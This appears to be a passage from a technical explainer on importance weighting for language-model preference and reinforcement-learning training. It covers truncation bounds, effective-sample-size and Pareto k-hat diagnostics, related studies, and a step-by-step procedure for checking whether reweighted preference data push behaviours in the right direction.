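The ESS and k-hat describe the raw weights, but a developer who has chosen a cap also needs to know how much harm it could do. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives a bound on this harm that requires no assumption about the tail. The paper uses logs from an advertising system to predict how the system would have performed with different settings. Its main method, which it calls clipping, is masking because it sets weights above the cap to zero, but an appendix extends the argument to truncation.

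Suppose $f$ is never negative and never exceeds $F$. Truncation at $c$ lowers the average by $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(W-c)_+f]$, which lies between 0 and $F$ times the removed weight $R$. Since exact weights average 1, $R$ is 1 minus the mean truncated weight, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(W,c)f]\ \le\ I\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(W,c)f]+F\,\big(1-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(W,c)]\big).$$

Both averages use only truncated weights, so they are easy to estimate. Adding up the excess weight in the sample would be a less reliable way to estimate $R$, because the sample may not include the largest excesses.

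In the three-response example, the largest loss is 1.31. With a cap of 2, the truncated average is 0.52 and the removed weight is 0.23, so the true average, which is 0.72, must lie between 0.52 and 0.83. Masking at the same cap removes 0.55 of the weight and gives a wider range, from 0.15 to 0.88.

The paper separates this range, which comes from poor coverage, from the uncertainty due to a finite sample. It estimates the sampling uncertainty with an empirical Bernstein bound, which combines the observed variance with the largest possible value. With 10,000 pairs and at least 85% confidence, the range in the example widens from 0.52–0.83 to about 0.50–0.88. More pairs from the same source would remove the extra width but not the original 0.30. More of the same data will therefore help if sampling error accounts for most of the range, but if coverage does, the remedy is a different source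 or a higher cap.

The bound also covers responses that the source cannot produce, because they lower the mean weight just as truncation does. In the example without C, the weights for pairs average only 0.25 before any cap. The bound then puts the average loss between 0.13 and 1.11, a range that includes the correct value of 0.72.

The bound is often too wide to be useful for long responses. In the lognormal model, a cap of $e$ leaves a win rate uncertain by 0.29 at 100 tokens and 0.75 at 400. The method also requires a quantity with a known maximum, such as a win rate or the share of pairs ranked correctly, neither of which can exceed 1. DPO's loss has no such maximum. The researchers got consistent results by setting the cap at the fifth largest weight in the data, though they admit that the theory requires choosing it before looking at the data.

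### What would have caught the hedging reversal?

If no pair can push the model by more than 1, truncation shifts the average push by at most the removed weight $R$, so the direction of the update must be right when the truncated push is larger than $R$. In the hedging example, a cap of 2 gives a push of +0.2 and removes 0.4 of the weight, so the exact push could be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.6. Because that range includes both signs, it would have been enough to question the update. In the variant where the rare group made up only 0.1% of the data, the truncated push is about 0.90 and the removed weight about 0.10, so the direction is right and truncation is harmless.

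The table shows the results of other checks for the original example.

| Check | Result with a cap of 2 | Reveals the reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| ESS of the truncated weights | improves | no |
| k-hat of the raw weights | low, since no weight exceeds 6 | no |
| Mean raw weight | 1 | no |
| Removed weight compared with the push | 0.4 against 0.2 | yes, as a possibility |
| Higher caps | push falls to zero, then turns negative | yes |
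| Removed weight by group | none from A, two thirds from B | yes, and shows the cause |

k-hat does give useful advice here. A low value for the raw weights suggests that exact weights are safe to use, so there was little reason to cap them at 2. It simply cannot show what a cap does to the direction of an update.

In the lognormal model, the mean raw weight of 10,000 pairs of 100-token responses has a standard error of 0.025, so a mean of 0.9 would be strong evidence of missing responses or wrong probabilities. With 400-token responses, the standard error is 0.55, and the same mean would be unremarkable. Exact weights average 1 for every prompt, so a developer can also check each group of prompts. For each group, 1 minus the mean truncated weight gives the weight that truncation removed.

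Testing several caps requires no new data or training, only computing the average push, or the gradient from a fixed set of pairs, at each cap and checking whether its direction changes. A small increase in the cap changes the average push by the size of the increase times the share of pairs above the cap times those pairs' average push. In the hedging example, 10% of pairs are above the cap and each pushes by −1, so every unit added to the cap lowers the result by 0.1. A result that barely changes is reassuring only while a fair number of pairs remain above the cap, because raising the cap beyond the largest weight in the sample has no effect.

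Checking the weights for a particular behaviour is harder, because exact weights need not average 1 within a group of responses. If the current model now hedges more, for example, the weights of hedged answers should average more than 1. One can compare each group's total weight before and after truncation, as in the table, but the total before truncation is unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail.

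A better comparison is between the weighted data and fresh responses from the current model, which need no preference labels. After truncation in the hedging example, group B has 33% of the weight but would make up 60% of fresh pairs. This comparison also reveals errors that no statistic of the weights can detect. If the denominator in the three-response example is a reference model equal to the target, A has 50% of the weight but makes up only 20% of the fresh responses. A behaviour missing from the dataset would appear among the fresh responses but have no weight. The comparison requires sorting responses into groups, by length, style or a classifier's judgment, and it will miss differences within a group.

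## Do weight diagnostics give warning in practice?

In reinforcement learning on old responses, the effective sample size (ESS) has fallen just before or just as training broke down, and some training methods now respond to it automatically. But the warning depends on computing the right ratios. In one set of experiments, the logged measures of mismatch stayed at exactly zero while the model moved very far from its data. This evidence all comes from reinforcement learning, because no preprint seems to report the ESS or Pareto k-hat for reweighted preference pairs.

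### The ESS when training starts to diverge

Li and colleagues also ran their test with old parameters on Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, and each step used eight responses to each of 64 prompts. In some runs they refreshed the inference engine by copying the model's current parameters to it. The table gives averages over three runs. As before, the deviation is the divergence from a model trained without mismatch, relative to the usual divergence between two such models. Accuracy was 33.4% before training and 57.6% after training without mismatch.

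| Correction | Deviation at step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Step 40 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios capped at 2 | 1.4 | 23.8 | 152 | 115 | 0.5% |
| Capped ratios with refreshes | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| Full method with refreshes | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 51.9% |

With capped ratios alone, the deviation began to climb at step 11, just as the ESS of the token ratios fell below half the sample size, so the ESS gave no advance warning. It was still useful, because the deviation isn't measured in an ordinary run. Measuring it requires training a second model on fresh responses, while the ESS needs only probabilities the software already has.

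Measuring the ESS also worked better than inferring it from the average log-ratio, $m$. If the ratios were lognormal, the ESS would be $e^{2m}$ of the sample and would fall to half at $m=-0.35$. It actually fell to half at $m=-0.15$, three steps earlier than the formula predicted, because a few tokens had much larger ratios than a lognormal distribution would produce.

Refreshing whenever the ESS fell below half cut the final deviation from 115 to 2.6, but one of the three runs still collapsed. The full method also removes the drift and applies PPO clipping relative to the version that generated the responses. It needed one refresh per run, compared with two, four and five in the runs with capped ratios.

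When Li and colleagues ran the full method without refreshes, two of its three runs ended with lower accuracy than the starting model. The deviation did not show this because they measured it on text written by the starting model. The collapse was visible only in the current model's own responses, where about 90% of the divergence from the starting model came from tokens that the starting model had given a probability below 0.1%, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. A fixed dataset contains hardly any such tokens, so statistics computed on it reveal little about them.

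The threshold of one half applies to single tokens and cannot be used for preference pairs. If the token log-ratios were independent and normal, a token ESS of one half would put the ESS for pairs of 100-token responses at practically zero. In the same study, the log-ratio of a whole response shifted by about 0.7 per step under old parameters. In the lognormal model, a shift that large in both responses lowers the ESS of the pairs to 6%. Pair weights could therefore become very uneven within a few steps, long before the token ratios look alarming.

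### Taking smaller steps when the ESS falls

*Stable Asynchrony* uses the ESS to set the learning rate. It weights whole responses, as preference training does, and caps the weights at 8. In one test, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. The ESS gave some warning in this test, because it declined and then collapsed before the divergence between the two policies rose sharply and accuracy dropped sharply.

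Their method multiplies the normal learning rate $\eta$ by a factor that depends on the ESS:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS share of this batch}}{\text{ESS share with fresh responses}}}.$$

The square root comes from a rule of thumb for optimisers such as AdamW, that the learning rate can double when the batch size quadruples. If the ESS falls to a quarter of its normal value, the learning rate halves. Huang and colleagues compute the ESS from the uncapped weights, so the cap cannot hide how uneven the weights are.

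The denominator matters because the ESS can be low even without old data. Huang and colleagues set the denominator to 1.0 for mathematics but to 0.55 for a task with tool use and responses of up to 12,288 tokens. An ESS of 55% was normal for that task, so it was no reason to slow down.

The method also subtracts a baseline from the rewards. The baseline is a weighted average of the rewards in the batch, in which responses with large importance weights and large gradients count most. This weighting minimises the variance of the update. The table compares the whole method on old responses with ordinary training on fresh ones.

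| Benchmark | Accuracy, fresh responses | GPU hours | Accuracy, old responses | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles | 38.4% | 143 | 41.9% | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 134 | 71.6% | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7% | 420 | 27.8% | 169 |

The accuracies are similar, so the main gain is speed. Most of the speedup comes from generating responses and training at the same time, which the method makes stable enough to use. With truncated weights alone, training collapsed on the tool-use task. On MATH-500, adjusting the learning rate and subtracting the baseline each improved on truncation alone, and using both worked best. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

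This method controls variance but does not reduce the bias from truncation. In the hedging example, a lower learning rate would only make the model move more slowly in the wrong direction.

*AIS* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third response to a low ESS, which is to weaken the correction. The method addresses the mismatch that arises when a lower-precision copy of the model generates the responses. It moves the truncated weights towards 1 when they are uneven, and also when the mismatch is too small to need correcting. However, it computes the ESS from the truncated weights, so a lower cap makes the weights look more reliable. The method beat a fixed cap in all 12 comparisons on two Qwen models. The paper reports that it matched or beat full-precision training in 11 of them, but the published accuracies show this in only eight, and they have no error bars.

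### Ratios computed against the wrong model

*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) shows how a software setting can disable these checks. Pan compared PPO clipping with SAN, a method that gives less weight to tokens that are unusually improbable under the current model and needs no source probabilities. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school problems and refreshed the model that wrote the responses only every 64 or 96 updates. With the 96-update interval, accuracy under PPO clipping peaked at 73–74% and then fell to between 10% and 28%. A variant of SAN finished at 75–77%, so it appeared clearly better.

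But PPO clipping had never taken effect. The software could use either of two denominators for the ratio, the probabilities recorded when the responses were generated or those the current model recomputed at the start of each update. Pan had used the recomputed probabilities. Because each batch had only one optimiser step, the numerator and denominator came from the same parameters, so every ratio was exactly 1. In all 21 baseline runs with an outdated source, the share of clipped tokens and the logged KL divergence were zero at every update.

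The true divergence from the source reached 7 to 9 nats (units of log-probability) per token at the longer interval, so the current model was typically 1,100 to 8,100 times less likely than the source to write each sampled token. The supposed PPO baseline did not correct for this divergence. Runs with truncated weights that used the recorded probabilities finished at 76–79%, level with the SAN variant. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* identifies the same weakness in training on fresh responses, where the ratio is always 1 and clipping never limits an update.

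Pair weights computed against DPO's reference model have the same flaw at the start of training, when they all equal 1.

In a second set of experiments, Pan traced a training collapse to repeated data, although a falling ESS had suggested that the importance weights failed because the data were old. A queue had supplied the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates, and the reward fell to zero in training with truncated weights. When each update received a new batch of the same age, truncated weights reached 67–68% accuracy on held-out problems, compared with 75–77% for SAN.

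A falling ESS can come from repeated training on a few responses as well as from old data. Preference training often makes several passes over the same pairs, so both causes can be present. Measuring the ESS on held-out pairs from the same source would help tell the two causes apart. If the ESS falls much further on the training pairs, repetition is probably responsible.

### Building a Pareto tail into training

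Pareto smoothing adjusts the weights after the model has changed. Cho and Xu (2026), in *Ordered Policy Optimization*, argue that this is too late for training, because each update creates the ratios that the smoothing then has to correct. Smoothing can make an average more accurate, but it doesn't provide an objective whose gradient moves the model towards better-behaved ratios.

They also argue that PPO's clipping range is a poor measure of reliability. In a control problem with exact formulas, most ratios fell outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, yet the tail shape $k$ was 0.49 and the variance was finite. PPO clipping also did not prevent heavy tails, because it stops a token's gradient without limiting its ratio. On six simulated robot tasks, k-hat for the raw ratios under PPO ranged from 0.47 to 1.00. The two highest values are rough because the generalised Pareto distribution fitted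 worst on those tasks.

Their method changes PPO's objective as follows:

1. Separate the samples in a batch by the sign of the advantage $A$. Sort the positive group by the ratio $\rho$ and the negative group by $1/\rho$.
2. Select the largest values in each group, using the rule of Vehtari and colleagues for how many belong to the tail.
3. Give the selected values targets from a generalised Pareto distribution with a fixed shape of 0.33 and scale of 0.1. Fitting a new distribution to each small batch would be too unstable.
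4. Let $\epsilon$ be the distance from 1 to the target ratio, or 0.2 for samples outside the tail, and maximise
$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

This expression is highest at $\rho=1+\epsilon$ when the advantage is positive and at $\rho=1-\epsilon$ when it is negative. Suppose 32 samples have positive advantages and the tail begins at a ratio of 1.3. The six largest ratios then get targets from 1.31 to 1.69. If the largest ratio is 5, the objective pulls it back towards 1.69, whereas PPO clipping would only stop pushing it higher.

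A shape of 0.33 keeps the third moment of the ratios finite, so by Cho and Xu's theorem, large errors become rare faster as the sample grows. Fitted k-hat values roughly followed the chosen shape during training, and 0.33 generally performed better than 0.49 or 0.70.

The method was among the strongest of six on the robot tasks, with five random seeds. On Atari games, with three seeds, it often matched or beat a method that uses the same quadratic penalty with a fixed $\epsilon$. The Atari comparison is more informative because it separates the effect of the Pareto targets from that of the penalty. Cho and Xu did not test language models. With a fixed preference set, such a penalty would mainly keep the model close to the source, much as DPO's penalty is meant to keep it close to the reference model.

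### A procedure for a fixed preference set

Some preference methods don't use importance weights. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) drops them because they are noisy and take a lot of computation to estimate, and argues that they matter little when the responses come from a model close to the current one. Developers can test that assumption on their own data. The procedure below combines the checks from reinforcement learning with checks on how much weight truncation removes and on the direction of an update.

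1. **Check the denominator.** Confirm that the weights use the probabilities of the model that wrote each response. If that model is available, score its responses again with the training software and compute the ESS of the resulting ratios. This gives a reference value like the one in *Stable Asynchrony*, because any spread in these ratios comes from the software.
2. **Compute raw log pair weights at several checkpoints.** Add up the token log-ratios of both responses, without truncation or a length adjustment. Do this at the start, several times during the first pass and at the end of each later pass. Include some pairs held out from training. Keep the weights as logarithms and subtract the largest before exponentiating, since the raw values may be too large for the computer to store. The ESS and k-hat are unaffected, but the mean weight and removed weight need the original scale.
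3. **Report the ESS, k-hat and mean of the raw weights, and the weight removed by the training cap.**
4. **Repeat this for groups of pairs.** Group them by kind of prompt, length and any behaviour that matters, such as hedging or flattery. For groups defined by their responses, compare each group's share of the total weight before and after truncation.
5. **Vary the cap.** Try 1, 2, 5, 10, $\sqrt n$ and no cap, and compute the average push on each behaviour at each value. A push that changes sign shows that the choice of cap decides what the model learns.
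6. **Collect a small set of fresh pairs.** Have the current model write two responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the dataset, and have the same judges label them under the same instructions. Compare how common each behaviour is and which way the judgments push it.

The first five steps need no new labels or further training. Only the sixth step shows how judges respond to what the model writes now. It also covers responses missing from the old data, like those in the collapsed runs of Li and colleagues.

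A few hundred pairs can be enough for a behaviour that appears in most of them. In the hedging example, fresh pairs would push hedging down 60% of the time and up 40%, for an average of −0.2, whereas the old data with a cap of 2 give +0.2. With 200 fresh pairs, the standard error is 0.07, so their average would be nearly three standard errors below zero. Behaviours that appear in few responses need more pairs, or prompts chosen to bring them out. Developers should keep the fresh pairs out of training, and if they use them to choose a cap, they need a second set to check that choice.

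### When to stop reweighting

Reweighting should stop when the fresh labels clearly push an important behaviour in the opposite direction from the truncated data, as in the hedging example. A difference of two standard errors is a reasonable minimum, with a stricter limit when checking many behaviours, since some will differ by chance. Reweighting should also stop if a behaviour is common in the fresh responses but almost absent from the dataset, because no cap can supply the missing judgments.

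Without fresh labels, a developer has to decide on weaker evidence. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024), which uses a neural network to fit statistical models quickly and then corrects the results with importance weights, sets a fixed limit. It accepts the correction if k-hat is at most 0.7 and otherwise moves on to another method. Exceeding that limit is also a sensible reason not to use exact weights in preference training. It is less decisive for truncated weights, which remain stable when the raw weights have a heavy tail. But if k-hat is too high, the exact weights can't be used to check whether the truncated ones move the model in the right direction. A developer should then stop if truncation removes enough weight to reverse the direction of an important training update.

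A low effective sample size (ESS) can warn that a weighted estimate is unreliable. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates treatment policies for stroke patients and cites 10% of the sample as a common minimum for the ESS. In one analysis, the ESS was 94 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.2%, and the largest weight was about $10^{15}$. Capping the weights at 10 made them less variable, but two estimates of the same policy's value still differed by 0.055, above the study's tolerance of 0.02.

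Other ways of repairing the weights also seem to fail when the ESS is very low. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusted estimated weights in simulated robot tasks. The average error fell by 81% where the ESS was at least 50% of the sample and by 75% where it was between 10% and 50%, but rose by 17% where it was below 10%. Neither study trained a language model, so an ESS below 10% is better treated as a reason to check more closely than as proof of failure.

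When a check fails, it is better to return to the last checkpoint that passed and collect new preference pairs from it than to continue on the same pairs without weights. In the hedging example, the unweighted update increases hedging by 0.8, four times as much as the update with a cap of 2. Collecting new pairs is equivalent to refreshing the inference engine, and the new weights would again start close to 1. If new labels cost too much, preference training should end at the last checkpoint that passed.
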